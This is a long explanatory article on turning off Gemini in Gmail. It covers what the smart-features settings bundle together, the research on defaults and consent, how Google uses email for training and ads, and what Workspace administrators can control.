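After turning Gemini off, people are most likely to notice that Gmail no longer adds flights and hotel bookings to Calendar when the confirmations arrive, so they have to enter them by hand. The Android Authority writer called this "a real shame" and thought Google could have made a switch that affected only Gemini. Someone who travels every week may prefer to put up with the summaries to keep the automatic calendar entries.

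Searching in Drive may also get a little worse, because Google stops suggesting files and keywords based on the person's activity.

The other losses are Gemini features, which someone who dislikes Gemini may not miss. Help Me Write and Proofread stop working, and so do Suggested Replies, because Google requires Workspace smart features for them. The older Smart Reply depends on the Gmail setting, so it should still work. According to Android Authority, people also can no longer set reminders in Google Tasks by talking to Gemini.

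Subscribers lose more. A person who pays for Google AI Pro and turns off the Workspace setting to stop the summaries also loses Gemini in Docs and Sheets, along with search answers and Proofread, two of the features the subscription was meant to add.

Hawkins (2026), in *Gmail's AI Summaries Highlight A Growing Problem With Google's Gemini Expansion*, objected to this, arguing that anyone who wants Gemini in Docs and Sheets has to accept it in Gmail. By Google's rules, that isn't quite true. They could leave the Workspace setting on and turn off the Gmail setting. Ellis found that this removes the summaries and search answers from Gmail, and since the settings are independent, Gemini should keep working in Docs. But they would also lose the tabs, Smart Compose, Smart Reply and the package and travel cards. Hawkins is right that users can't keep Gemini in Docs and remove it from Gmail without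 giving up unrelated features.

So the better choice depends on which older functions a person would miss:

- Someone who wants the tabs should turn off the Workspace setting.
- Someone who wants Gmail events in Calendar, or Gemini in Docs, should turn off the Gmail setting.
- Someone who wants both the tabs and the Calendar events can't get rid of the summaries at all, and can only minimise them.

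### What can go wrong

Confusingly, Gemini's icons stay where they were after you opt out. Clicking one seems to have different results depending on which setting you turned off. After turning off the Gmail setting, Ellis still saw the Gemini icon but got an error when trying to send Gemini a message. After turning off the Workspace setting, the Android Authority writer clicked the Gemini and Help Me Write icons and got a prompt to turn the setting back on. Kenney described the same prompts in August 2026, and wrote that Gemini does nothing in the background while the setting is off. An error or a prompt therefore suggests that the opt-out worked, even though it looks as if something has broken or Google has ignored the choice.

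The prompts make it easy to undo the choice by accident. Make Tech Easier warns that anyone who taps "Turn on" will reactivate Gemini on every device that uses the account. PiunikaWeb complained of "nagging pop-ups" prompting people to switch the features back on. According to Engadget, if the Gmail setting is off, Gmail displays a notice at the top of the screen that sorting the inbox into categories requires smart features. Someone who wants the tabs back might respond to that notice without realising that it could bring back the summaries too.

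Having several accounts is another common problem, because the settings belong to an account and not to a phone or computer. A person with two personal addresses has to change them twice. This is easy to overlook in the phone app, which can show mail from all accounts in one list. Summaries would then appear on some threads and not on others, which could make the setting seem unreliable. On work and school accounts, an administrator also has some control over Gemini. Engadget found that turning off the Workspace setting on a work account did not remove Gemini from Docs and Sheets.

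Changes don't always carry over from a computer to a phone, either. Google says that changes apply on all devices where a person is signed in, but it also warns that some changes made on a computer don't show up in the mobile app, without specifying which. iDownloadBlog says that changing the settings on one device is enough. That is probably true most of the time, but checking the phone as well takes only a minute. Google also advises people to update the Gmail app if it doesn't notify them about a change.

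The most worrying reports are of settings coming back on after users had turned them off. In November 2025, during the rumours about AI training, The Verge's *Google denies ‘misleading’ reports of Gmail using your emails to train AI* mentioned that a staff member had opted out of some smart features and later found them on again. Google spokesperson Jenny Thomson said in the same article, "we have not changed anyone's settings".

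Both could be telling the truth. The staff member may have accepted one of the prompts without noticing, opted out on a different account, or been confused by a change to the settings. The Verge noted that Google had updated the settings in January 2025, and according to Google's help page, an update split one control into the two that now cover Workspace and other products. Someone who had opted out before then might later have seen a new switch and thought it was an old one that had been turned back on. Google may still have made a mistake with some accounts.

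The same month, Brinkmann (2025) described a similar case from Europe in *Gemini in Gmail may have been enabled by default*. Smart features were on in one account, although Google says they are off by default in the European Union. This is weaker evidence of a fault, since the user could have turned them on years earlier, before they had anything to do with Gemini, and forgotten.

These are two journalists' experiences, and there is no count of how often this happens. Along with the complaints Weinstein received, they are a good reason to recheck the settings every few months, but they don't show that Google overrides people's choices.

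### How to check that it worked

The first step is to refresh every open Gmail tab, because Google warns that a change may not apply in other tabs and windows until then. The next is to reopen the settings and check that the switches are still off. PiunikaWeb suggests signing out and back in to make sure the changes have stuck.

The best way to check that the opt-out worked is to open a long thread that used to have an automatic summary, since Gmail doesn't summarise every conversation even when the features are on. The "Summarize this email" button may still be there after a successful opt-out, as other Gemini buttons are, but clicking it shouldn't produce a summary. If it brings up an offer to turn smart features on, closing the offer without accepting keeps them off.

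People who had AI answers in search can check that Gemini is off by typing a question into the search bar, such as when their next flight leaves. They should get only a list of emails. According to Workalizer, the star on the search icon may also disappear and leave a plain magnifying glass, but this sign is less reliable because Google can redesign an icon at any time.

A missing Gemini icon isn't a reliable sign that Gemini is off, either. In May 2026, Google said that Pro and Ultra subscribers in the United States might no longer see the "Ask Gemini" button or be able to open the side panel, because it was moving those functions into other parts of Gmail. A subscriber could therefore still get summaries without seeing an icon.

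Someone who turned off only the Workspace setting should also check that the Primary, Social and Promotions tabs are still there. If they are gone, the Gmail setting is probably off too, and turning it back on should restore them. The summaries shouldn't return as long as the Workspace setting stays off.

Then repeat the checks in the phone app, for each account.

If an offer to help with writing still appears on a computer after these steps, it may come from the browser. Chrome has its own Gemini features, including one also called "Help me write", and Gmail's settings don't affect them. Kenney says to turn them off under "AI innovations" in Chrome's settings. If the offer doesn't appear when you open the same Gmail account in Firefox or Safari, it probably came from Chrome.

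## Why is there no separate switch for Gemini?

Google does not appear to have explained why Gmail has no switch that controls only Gemini. The most likely reason is that Google designed the smart-features settings in 2020, before Gemini existed, to control where it could use people's data. It later put Gemini under those same settings. That would explain how summaries and inbox tabs came to share a checkbox, but not why they still do, since Google has given several less noticeable features, such as Smart Compose, their own switches.

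### How old and new features ended up together

Google announced the original settings on 16 November 2020. Manoharan (2020), in *New settings for smart features and personalization in Gmail*, said that people could already turn some smart features on or off individually. The new part was "a clearer choice over the data processing that makes them possible". Someone who didn't want Google's software to use their messages this way could now refuse all the features at once.

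Manoharan, a Google product manager, attributed the change to Google's own research on users and to regulators, who wanted people to have choices about their data that they could understand and act on. In a notice to users, Google also said it wanted to "help support compliance requirements".

There were two settings from the start. The Gmail setting covered Gmail, Chat and Meet, as it does now. The second let other Google products use the same data, for example to show restaurant bookings in Maps or have Google Assistant remind people about bills. SlashGear (2020) reported that Google would present the choice in a two-page pop-up, which would first ask users whether they wanted to continue using smart features. Those who agreed were accepting features like tabs and Smart Compose.

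In January 2025 Google split the second setting in two according to where features appear, with one setting for features inside Workspace and another for features in products such as Maps and Wallet. Kim (2025), in *Updated smart feature settings give users increased choice and control*, promised "even more granular control" and said that the Gmail setting and Google's handling of data would stay the same.

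9to5Google's *New settings for ‘Google Workspace smart features’* listed Gemini's summaries and drafts under the new Workspace setting, along with flights in Calendar and personalised search. Google had an obvious opportunity to give Gemini its own switch when it split the old setting, but it divided the features differently. The split still helped people who wanted to refuse Gemini, because under the old setting they would apparently have had to give up restaurant bookings in Maps and passes in Wallet as well.

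Thread summaries need both the Gmail setting and the Workspace setting, so a person who said yes to tabs in 2020 had already turned on one of the two.

Manoharan had written that Google wanted people to use smart features "because you find value in using them, not because they're simply there". That is hard to reconcile with the January 2026 launch, when summaries appeared above the messages of Americans who hadn't asked for them.

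### The case against bundling

Ellis prefers to write emails without help and doesn't want a chatbot to summarise them. Ellis at first thought ignoring Gemini would be enough, but the summaries appeared anyway.

The only effective way to refuse Gemini is to turn off a setting, and each setting that works also controls older features. Ellis objected that automatic filtering existed "long before Gemini" but now depends on the same checkbox. Engadget called this "a design decision that actively discourages users from disabling Gemini integration". Hawkins, writing for BGR, described the controls as "all-or-nothing" and "far too simplistic". Hawkins likes using Gemini to make tables in Sheets and organise files in Drive, but doesn't want it reading email.

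This matters for consent because people who keep the settings on may be doing so for the older features. Suppose having flights appear in Calendar is worth $3 a month to someone who would pay $1 a month to be rid of the summaries. If they can only have both or neither, they are $2 better off keeping both. To Google, they look the same as someone who loves the summaries. In general, people will stay opted in as long as they value the older features more than they dislike Gemini, so the number who stay is poor evidence of how many want Gemini.

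The argument applies most clearly to people who want both the tabs and the Calendar events. It is weaker for people who want only the tabs, because they can turn off the Workspace setting. But they have to know that this option exists, and they can't tell that from the names of the settings.

The argument also doesn't show that most users object to Gemini, only that Google can't treat staying opted in as agreement. Many of those who stay may like the summaries or not care about them.

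Ellis wrote that Gemini's inclusion by default "feels particularly intrusive", because emails can contain private information and Gemini summarises them unprompted. Anyone who accepted Gmail's tabs had already let Google's software analyse their private messages, and software companies often add features without offering a switch for each one. But a paragraph retelling a conversation with your doctor makes the analysis more obvious than a tab labelled Promotions does. A more substantial difference is that Gemini can write about the content of messages and answer questions about them, while the tabs only sort them.

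Different switches would address these objections. Someone who finds the summaries annoying would be happy with a button that hides them. Hawkins, who has "no interest in feeding Google any more of their information", would need one that stops Gemini from processing email.

### Google's side

Google justifies the settings by saying that they give people control and are easy to understand. Both claims are reasonable, within limits. Since January 2025, people have been able to keep their email out of Maps without losing Calendar events, which is more control than they had before, though not the kind the critics want.

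Google's help page suggests another reason for grouping the features, although Google doesn't present it as an answer to critics. Google defines each setting by which data it may use and for which products. By that logic, tabs and thread summaries belong together because both depend on the content of a person's messages, whether Gemini or an older program processes them.

An advantage of the combined setting is that someone who objects to any automated use of their email, beyond what Gmail needs to function, can refuse it all in one place. If there were a switch labelled "Gemini", people might turn it off and wrongly assume that Google's software had stopped analysing their messages, when it was still doing so for the tabs and Smart Compose. These reasons are inferred from how the settings work, and Google did not give them in its announcements.

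But Google can control data with one setting and also offer smaller switches, as it did in 2020 and still does. It could presumably add a switch for thread summaries without changing the broader settings.

Google already offers separate AI controls elsewhere. Kenney notes that Chrome and Google Photos have their own AI settings, and Ellis says people can use individual toggles to connect certain apps to the Gemini assistant. A separate switch for Gemini in Gmail is therefore probably possible, though these examples don't show how much work it would take.

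It may become harder to define what a separate Gemini switch should turn off. Whitwam (2026) wrote in the Ars Technica article *Google announces AI Overviews in Gmail search, experimental AI-organized inbox* that the January features would make Gemini "an even more integral part of Gmail". Since then, Google has begun moving functions from the Gemini side panel into the rest of Gmail. A switch for thread summaries alone would avoid much of this problem because thread summaries are easy to identify.

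Hawkins conceded that a single control makes some sense, since many people want to turn Gemini off altogether. They could still do that if Google added individual switches.

Google's motive is unclear. The settings discourage people from opting out, and Google has an obvious interest in getting people to use Gemini, but it could have ended up with the same design just by trying to avoid a long page of switches. Engadget left the motive open in one passage, and that position is better supported than its later conclusion that "Google really wants to dissuade you from disabling Gemini".

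### What Google's surveys show

Google also argues that people want AI that knows about them. The day before the launch, Blake Barnes told reporters that Google had recently surveyed its users. According to Munis, Barnes said 85% of respondents thought AI in Gmail was most helpful "when it leverages their content to generate tailored responses".

Il Sole 24 Ore attributed the figure to Google's internal data, but Google does not appear to have published the question, the number of people who answered or how it chose them. Without the question, readers can't tell whether people could say they didn't want AI in Gmail at all.

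Even if the survey was a good one, the figure isn't evidence for bundling, because it measures which kind of AI people find most helpful, not whether they want the features on by default or would like a separate switch. Someone who never wants to see a summary could easily agree that a personalised one would be more useful than a generic one.

Munis also reported that 92% of knowledge workers aged 22 to 39 want AI with personalisation. Google (2025) commissioned that survey from The Harris Poll, which questioned more than 1,000 people in the United States. All of them held or wanted a leadership position at work, which neither Munis nor Il Sole 24 Ore mentioned. Ambitious young office workers are probably keener on AI than Gmail's users in general.

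Munis also cited internal Google data that 70% of enterprise users who tried Help Me Write in Docs or Gmail took Gemini's suggestion. This is better evidence that the tool is useful, because it measures what people did. But those users had chosen to click a button, and automatic summaries appear without a click, so the figure doesn't show how many people would have chosen to get one.

### Barnes's three kinds of user

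In March, Barnes gave a more nuanced account of what people want in an interview with Lichtenberg (2026), *Google’s guru of Gmail says there are 3 different types*. He said some users are eager to try new ways of working and willing to take risks. Others are cautious and "aren't sure what they'd like the relationship to be with AI". The rest are everyday users who want "useful AI solving a specific problem for them" without having to configure anything complicated.

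The everyday users are the best argument for turning features on by default. If they would like the summaries but never open the settings, they would never get them under an opt-in system. The cautious users are a reason to ask first, or at least to let people try one feature without accepting the rest. Both points are inferences, because Barnes did not connect the groups to the design of the settings. But if Google believes that many of its users are still deciding what they think of AI, a bundled default suits those users badly.

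In the interview, Barnes's example of something "totally opt-in" was connecting Personal Intelligence to the Gemini app, but a reader could easily think the phrase referred to Gemini in Gmail. Lichtenberg concluded that cautious people would adopt the technology only when they were ready, which isn't true of the summaries Google had switched on two months earlier.

Barnes also said that trust takes many years to earn and "can be lost very quickly". He expects Gmail to move gradually from suggesting replies to suggesting actions for approval, and eventually to let people have it send certain emails automatically. Separate switches will matter more if that happens, since someone might want summaries but strongly object to Gmail sending emails in their name.

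### How strongly defaults affect people

Research on defaults gives good reason to think that many people keep a setting because it was already on. In *When and why defaults influence decisions*, Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019) combined 58 sets of results covering 73,675 people. Each set compared opt-in and opt-out versions of the same choice. On average, the opt-out version raised uptake by 0.68 standard deviations, a medium-sized effect by the usual conventions. In yes-or-no decisions, the difference averaged about 27 percentage points. For example, if 40% of people would opt in to something, an effect of that size would mean that about 67% would keep it if they had to opt out.

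The results varied a lot, though. Of the 58 comparisons, 46 found that the default clearly increased uptake, ten found no clear effect and two found the opposite. Defaults had stronger effects on decisions about buying products or services, and when people were likely to see the default as a recommendation or as the status quo. Gmail's settings fit that last condition well, since many people had used smart features for years before Google added Gemini. But Jachimowicz and colleagues cite research showing that defaults have less influence on people who distrust whoever set them, and some Gmail users distrust Google.

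Surprisingly, they found no sign that defaults worked better when opting out took more effort. But few of the studies varied the effort, so we can't conclude much about Gmail from this. *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* reports an average effect of 0.67 standard deviations for making an option less convenient, but that estimate comes from only five results, with a plausible range of 0.14 to 1.19.

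Some researchers think published research as a whole exaggerates how easily people can be steered. Journals tend to publish studies that find an effect, so the average effect looks larger than it is. *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed a large collection of studies on nudges, which change how a choice is presented without removing any options. After correction for this bias, no evidence remained that nudges work overall. But defaults are only one kind of nudge, and Jachimowicz and colleagues found that the studies missing from their own collection, if anything, had larger effects. It seems safer to trust that defaults often matter than to rely on the 27-point figure.

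### What cookie notices add

Experiments on cookie notices, which ask website visitors for permission to track them, are closer to Gmail because they involve decisions about personal data. In *(Un)informed Consent*, Utz, Degeling and colleagues (2019) ran three such experiments, with 82,890 visitors in all, on a German shopping website. In the second, they showed each of about 36,000 people one of nine notices, assigned in turn. Some notices listed categories of cookies, or the companies behind them, with the boxes already ticked, while others left the same boxes unticked.

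With the boxes ticked in advance, about 30% of visitors on phones and 10% on computers accepted everything. With the boxes unticked, fewer than 0.1% did. Most of the others ignored the notice. Utz and colleagues also compared visitors who had either accepted or declined every category with data from Cookiebot, a company that supplies such notices to other websites:

| Visitors who accepted or declined everything | Accepted when boxes were unticked | Accepted when boxes were ticked in advance |
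|---|---|---|
| On the German shopping website | 0.16% | 83.55% |
| On about 2,000 websites using Cookiebot | 5.59% | 98.84% |

The Cookiebot figures come from about 3 million records, so the result was not limited to one shop. Most people apparently submitted whatever was already on the screen. The differences are too large for nearly everyone who accepted to have wanted tracking. Utz and colleagues concluded that opt-out notices are unlikely to produce meaningful consent.

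They also found that when a notice offered only "Accept" and "Decline" for all cookies together, more people accepted than declined. When people could choose each category or company separately and nothing was ticked in advance, hardly anyone accepted them all. The researchers thought bundling the choices might explain the first result. But accepting everything was also much less work when it took one click, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

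Roughly as many visitors declined cookies when it took five or six more clicks as when they could do it with one button, so the extra clicks did not seem to deter people who were determined to refuse. If Gmail users are similar, having to go through the settings may deter fewer objectors than losing features they rely on. In a follow-up survey, 21 of 94 people thought the website would work only if they accepted cookies. Gmail users could similarly fear that turning off "smart features" will break their email, though Manoharan promised that it wouldn't.

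Later experiments suggest that hiding the option to decline affects people's choices more than highlighting the accept button in colour. According to *Cookiescanner* (2023), two teams failed to confirm that colour highlighting has an effect, but one of them found a strong effect when the option to decline was a link instead of a button. In Gmail, the option to decline is several clicks away on a settings page.

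### Would the same happen in Gmail?

The effect probably runs in the same direction in Gmail, but the numbers don't apply there. A cookie notice tells people they have a decision to make, whereas many Gmail users may not have seen the settings since Gemini arrived, which should make the default even more powerful. On the other hand, people see a cookie notice for a few seconds and get little visible benefit from accepting, while Gmail users see the summaries repeatedly. That gives them more time to decide whether they like the summaries and more reason to look for the setting if they don't.

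None of these studies tested Gmail's combination, in which Gemini is on by default and turning it off also removes older features. Both the default and the loss of features should increase the number of people who leave Gemini on. Google has not published an opt-out rate, so there is no way to tell how much either contributes, or how many people leave it on because they want it.

Google could test whether users want a separate switch by giving a random group one for thread summaries, telling them about it, and comparing how many turn the summaries off with how many do so under the existing settings. If hardly anyone used the new switch, the critics' case against bundling would be much weaker. If many people did, Google would know that they had been putting up with Gemini to keep the features bundled with it.

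## Does Google train Gemini on your email, and what does opting out change?

Google says it doesn't train Gemini on the emails in people's Gmail accounts, and a widely shared claim in November 2025 that it did seems to have come from a misreading of the settings. But people who connect Gmail to the Gemini app or to Google Search can end up letting Google train its models on summaries and excerpts of their emails, and sometimes on a whole email. Turning off smart features mainly changes whether Google can use email to run and improve those features, rather than whether it can train Gemini on email.

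### Reading, improving and training

When Gemini summarises a thread, it reads the messages without changing the underlying model. During training, Google adjusts the numbers that determine the model's output, and pieces of the training material can occasionally resurface in answers to other people. That is a good reason to worry more about training than about a summary that only the account holder sees.

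Barnes's "private room" comparison describes how Gemini reads email and includes a promise that data doesn't leave the room to train Gemini. Google makes the same promise in writing in *Learn how Gemini in Gmail, Calendar, Chat, Docs, Drive, Sheets, Slides, Meet*, which says that Gemini in Gmail "doesn't use your content to train or improve Gemini". Google also says there that people's prompts and Gemini's output aren't stored without their permission.

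Google addresses that promise to "users with Google AI plans", meaning subscribers. It still did so in October 2026, months after people with free accounts had started getting thread summaries. Free users have to rely on a broader commitment on the same page, which says that Google doesn't use any Workspace user's data to train the models behind "Gemini, Search, and other systems outside of Workspace" without permission. Google probably wrote the narrower promise when only subscribers had Gemini in Gmail and never updated it. Its public denial in November 2025 didn't distinguish between free and paying users.

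People give the "permission" mentioned in the broader commitment when they connect Gmail to the Gemini app or Search, for example. The phrase "outside of Workspace" also allows Google to use email to improve features inside Workspace, which it openly does. Google tells users that while smart features are on, "your data may be used to improve these features". In 2024 it wrote more explicitly of improving "the models that power smart features". One of its examples is Smart Compose, which it developed partly by processing aggregated Gmail data. Google also anonymises or aggregates records of what people do, such as rejecting a spelling suggestion or reporting spam, and learns from them.

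So Google does use email to develop AI in some ways, but it says it doesn't train Gemini or other generative models on the content. It is hard to tell where improving a feature stops and training begins, because thread summaries are a smart feature and Gemini writes them. If both of Google's statements are true, it must improve the summaries without training Gemini on email, perhaps by changing the instructions it gives the model. Google doesn't explain this to users.

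### The November 2025 rumour

On 19 November 2025, Dave Jones, who runs the electronics video blog EEVblog, posted a warning on X to "everyone using Gmail". He wrote that Google had "automatically OPTED IN" users to let Gmail access all their private messages and attachments "to train AI models", and he told people to turn off smart features in two places. BGR later reproduced the post in full.

The security company Malwarebytes picked up the story the next day in *Gmail can read your emails and attachments* (2025). It cited reports that Google had begun opting people in automatically, explained how to opt out, and told readers to do so in both places, "or AI training may continue".

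Google replied on 21 November from Gmail's X account. It said that it hadn't changed anyone's settings, that smart features had existed for many years, and that "We do not use your Gmail content to train our Gemini AI model."

The fact-checking site Snopes received the same statement and followed the instructions in Jones's post. It found the smart-features box already ticked in one professional inbox and two personal ones. BGR reported that ZDNet had found the settings on in three accounts, two of them created for the check. BGR's writer looked at three more. Smart features were still off in one, where the writer had left them off long before. In another, they were on for Gmail but not for Workspace.

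BGR concluded that Google didn't seem to be turning the features on without consent. The account where they stayed off supports Google's statement that it hadn't changed people's settings. But the box was already ticked in ZDNet's new accounts, which suggests that new users don't really consent unless Google asks them during sign-up.

On 22 November Malwarebytes corrected its article and admitted that it had "contributed to a perfect storm of misunderstanding". The correction was a bit untidy, because it left the warning about AI training in the instructions and repeated Google's position that the settings were opt-in, although Snopes and ZDNet had found them turned on.

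As far as anyone has shown, Jones was wrong about training and about Google having just opted everyone in. But many people had smart features on and didn't remember agreeing to them, and Gmail's software did process their messages. Jones was also right that there were two places to turn the features off.

Malwarebytes blamed the mistake on Google's vague new wording, the recent move of the settings to a more visible place, and the word "smart", which many people take to mean AI. A lawsuit over Gemini's access to Gmail had also just been in the news. Google's own explanation was easy to misread too. It says Google may use people's data "to improve these features", and Gemini is among the features, so a reader could reasonably conclude that Google is using their data to improve Gemini.

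### What opting out stops, and what it doesn't

Turning off a smart-features setting stops Google from using a person's content to provide or improve the features under that setting. Google says Gemini's training data never included users' email, so turning off the setting doesn't remove any email from it.

Turning off only the Workspace setting removes the summaries and keeps the tabs, but it still lets Google use a person's messages to run and improve the tabs and Smart Compose. That is a sensible compromise for someone who finds the summaries annoying. Anyone who objects to Google using their email content at all would need to turn off all three settings.

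Even then, Gmail's software scans messages for spam and security threats, and Google stores the emails because it couldn't otherwise provide the service.

Opting out also doesn't undo Google's past use of someone's email. Google warns that "learnings developed from this improvement process may persist" after someone turns off a setting or even deletes the data, but it doesn't define "learnings". Presumably, if Smart Compose has become better at finishing a certain kind of sentence by using patterns in millions of people's emails, it stays better after one of those people opts out. Google says it no longer actively processes that person's content for improvement, so opting out earlier leaves it with less to learn from.

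Opting out doesn't control what happens in other people's accounts. In *Google Left AI Surveillance Switched On in Your Gmail*, the lawyer Jackson (2026) pointed out that if a recipient uses Gmail with smart features on, Gemini can summarise the sender's email there, whatever the sender has chosen. Jackson uses Signal, an encrypted messaging app, with every client for this reason. Jackson is right about this limit, and it matters more if the recipient has also connected Gmail to the Gemini app or Search. But "surveillance" is a strong word for a summary shown to the person who received the email anyway.

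### Connecting Gmail to the Gemini app or Search

On 14 January 2026, six days after the Gmail launch, Google introduced Personal Intelligence. Google's *Building Personal Intelligence* describes a beta version in the Gemini app for people who chose to connect apps such as Gmail and Google Photos. Google soon offered subscribers the same option for AI Mode, the part of Search that answers questions conversationally, according to its *Personal Intelligence in AI Mode in Search*. Someone who has connected Gmail can ask for their car's tyre size, for example, and get it from an old email.

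The name "Gemini" is very confusing here because it covers two products that can read the same email but follow different rules. The one in Gmail follows the rules for Workspace. The other is the Gemini app, which has its own website and phone apps.

Google's *About personalization with Connected Apps* says that Google trains generative models on activity in the Gemini app, including data from connected apps, if the Keep Activity setting is on. Google says it doesn't train "directly" on the Gmail inbox. Instead, Gemini draws summaries, excerpts and inferences from relevant emails to answer a question.

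Google describes the same process for Search and explicitly says that it trains its models on that material. If someone asks AI Mode for restaurants near their hotel, it might look up the reservation and flight itinerary in their email and summarise them. Google can then train on the summary. Google says that when an email is short or especially relevant, "the summary may just be the email". The word "directly" therefore offers less protection than it seems to. It does mean that Google doesn't train on the whole inbox, and Google says it takes steps to reduce the personal information before training.

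Human reviewers also see some of this data. Google advises people not to connect apps containing confidential information they wouldn't want a reviewer to see, which would exclude most people's inboxes. *Google opens consumer Drive and email to human review* (O'Shei, 2026), published on 10 November, said Google had "quietly reversed" a 2023 promise to keep reviewers away from personal emails. But Google was already giving its warning about confidential information in April, at least for Search.

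O'Shei, who teaches app development, also warned that a casual question to the Gemini app can bring an email into the chat without the user mentioning Gmail. The post relies on someone else's code repository, so it is weaker evidence than Google's own notices. But the warning fits the purpose of Personal Intelligence, which is to find relevant information without being told where to look.

Barnes's "private room" therefore describes only Gemini in Gmail, not what happens after someone connects Gmail to the other two products.

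### How to disconnect Gmail, and what Google keeps

The connections to the Gemini app and to Search are separate, so anyone who has made both has to undo both. For the Gemini app, Google directs people to its "Connected Apps" settings, where they can disconnect Google Workspace. For Search, Shah (2026), in *Don't want Google using your Gmail or Photos info for ads?*, gives these steps:

1. Open your Google Account and go to "Data & privacy".
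2. Under "Personalization & activity", click "Personalization settings", then "Manage Personalized Recommendations in Search services".
3. Under "Additional Personal Intelligence", choose "Connected Content Apps".
4. Click "Connected" next to Google Workspace. Do the same for Google Photos if you want to disconnect that too.

Disconnecting doesn't delete what Google has already saved, and Google says it can still train models on data in a person's Search Services History. The person has to delete that data separately, on the page where Google lists their activity. The Gemini app has its own history, which works the same way.

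How long Google keeps Gemini app chats depends mainly on Keep Activity and on whether a reviewer has seen them. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* gave these periods in May 2026:

| Gemini app data | How long Google keeps it |
|---|---|
| Chats with Keep Activity on | 18 months by default; the user can choose 3 months, 36 months or no automatic deletion |
| Temporary chats, and chats with Keep Activity off | 72 hours |
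| Chats that human reviewers have seen | Up to three years, even if the user deletes them |
| Feedback that reviewers have seen, with related chats | Up to three years |

Google disconnects chats from a person's account before sending them to outside reviewers, so it doesn't delete the reviewed chats when the person clears their history. An email about a medical appointment could stay in a reviewed chat long after the person deletes both the email and the chat.

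Turning off Keep Activity stops Google from training on future chats, unless the user sends feedback. Feedback can include up to 24 hours of earlier chats and any files in them. Turning the setting off also disconnects the Gemini app from Gmail, because the Workspace connection requires it. But if someone turns Keep Activity on again later, perhaps to get their chat history back, Gemini regains access to any apps they had connected before, so it is safer to disconnect Workspace as well.

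Keep Activity doesn't control thread summaries in Gmail, so a person could turn it off, disconnect everything and still see a summary above a long thread.

### Can Google use your email for ads?

In some cases it now can, but only through the connection to Search. Google stopped using the content of personal inboxes for ads years ago. According to MindLounge's *When AI reads your email* (2026), it promised in June 2017 not to use or scan that content for ads, and repeated the promise in May 2021.

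Personal Intelligence made this less certain. When Jared Newman asked about it for Fast Company, Google said it wasn't using the feature for ads at the time but didn't promise it never would. Lena Cohen of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Newman it was "unacceptable that it takes a journalist asking the company" to find out. Newman noted that Google's privacy policy still ruled out personalised ads based on Gmail, and suggested checking that sentence for changes.

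Google changed its privacy policy on 16 October 2026. The old version said that Google didn't show people "personalized ads based on your content from Drive, Gmail, or Photos". The new one adds "unless you choose to make data from these services available" to other parts of Google that personalise ads. Sood (2026) reported the change in Android Authority on 23 October, in *Google makes a privacy policy exception*. Ghedin (2026), in *Blink and you missed it*, credited Android Authority with spotting it first.

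The reports are accurate if they include the condition. The exception doesn't cover someone who has only left Gmail's smart features on. Ghedin read the exception as covering anything people share with "Gemini or AI Mode", which seems too broad. In *The ad exception for Gmail and Photos data in Google's privacy policy*, the Taiwan-based community anoni.net (2026) compared the two versions and found that Google names Search as the service that may use the data for ads. In May, Google said it didn't use Gemini app chats for ads and would tell people clearly if that changed. Shah reported in November that data from the Gemini app was still exempt.

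The single click that connects Gmail to Search also opens it to Maps, Shopping, Flights, Hotels, News and several other services, according to a Google help page cited by anoni.net. Google told Ars Technica that connecting apps is entirely opt-in and that it won't base ads directly on the inbox. But it also says Search may use summaries, excerpts and inferences from email to personalise what people see, and adds, "That same info may be used to show you ads".

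The word "directly" again matters, because an advertiser selling removal services only needs to reach people about to move house, not read their email. MindLounge makes a similar point, which Google's assurance that advertisers don't get access to the inbox doesn't address. Google still forbids personalised ads based on sensitive categories such as health, religion and sexual orientation. MindLounge also reported at the start of November that ads in AI Mode were still in testing, so few people may have seen one shaped by their email.

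Google's point about opting in is also weaker for people who connected Gmail between January and mid-October. They agreed to let Search read their email when the privacy policy said Google wouldn't use it for personalised ads, but now it might unless they disconnect. Shah doubted that most people would have agreed to this if Google had asked.

Google's other pages can give the wrong impression too. *How Gmail protects your privacy & keeps you in control* says "we do not process email content to serve ads", and that ads in the Promotions and Social tabs reflect people's online activity instead. That may well be true of ads inside Gmail. On its page about Gemini in Workspace, Google similarly says it doesn't "collect, scan, or use your content" there for advertising. The warning about Personal Intelligence that follows mentions only model training and improvement. A careful reader could finish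 both pages without learning about the exception for ads.

### Which of these statements can outsiders check?

ZDNet tested the default setting by creating new accounts. Users can check whether changing the settings stops the summaries, see which apps they have connected, and read or delete their saved history. Google keeps old versions of its privacy policy online, so Ghedin and anoni.net could compare the wording before and after 16 October.

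Outsiders can't check whether Google keeps Gmail content out of Gemini's training data. If someone put an invented phrase in their emails and Gemini later didn't recognize it, that would prove little, because models rarely repeat something that appeared only once in training. Users also have to take Google's word that its employees don't look at their emails, that it removes personal information before review, and that its "learnings" can't be traced back to them, if Google means to claim that.

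Google says that independent auditors check its practices against international standards. That offers some reassurance, but Google doesn't say there whether the auditors inspected the training data.

There are still reasons to believe Google's denial. The company has repeatedly made it in public and in specific terms, and would risk serious legal trouble if it were false. It also admits to training on data from connected accounts, which makes it less likely to be hiding the same practice elsewhere.

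A true statement about what Google does now doesn't commit the company to doing the same next year. In its reply to the November 2025 rumour, Google also said that it was "always transparent and clear" about changes to its terms and policies. Eleven months later it added the advertising exception, which Android Authority didn't notice until a week after that.

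## What can employers and schools turn off?

In January 2025, a year before the Gmail launch, Google added Gemini to its business plans, and many administrators found they couldn't remove it. They have more control now, but less than Google's announcements imply. Most administrators can turn smart features off by default, but any employee or student can turn them back on. Only certain business and education plans let an administrator turn Gemini off in Gmail so that it stays off.

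### What happened in January 2025

Organisations used to buy Gemini for Workspace as an add-on. In mid-January 2025 Google included it in Business and Enterprise plans, stopped selling the add-on and raised prices by about $1, $2 or $4 per user per month, according to Information Age. Workers found a Gemini button in the corner of Gmail and suggestions to "Polish" their drafts. A pop-up introducing the features offered "Continue" and "Learn more", but no way to decline.

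The technology news site 404 Media had also been opted in, and one of its writers tried to opt the whole company out. The writer's guide, *Opting Out of Gmail's Gemini AI Summaries Is a Mess*, had a headline that continued "Here's How to Do It, We Think". Information Age reported that 404 Media had turned off the settings "Gemini app" and "Gemini for Workspace", and that neither removed Gemini from Gmail. At least "Gemini app" was the wrong setting, because it controls the separate chatbot. Google now warns administrators that it has no effect on AI features in Workspace, but the names are still similar enough for an administrator to make the same mistake.

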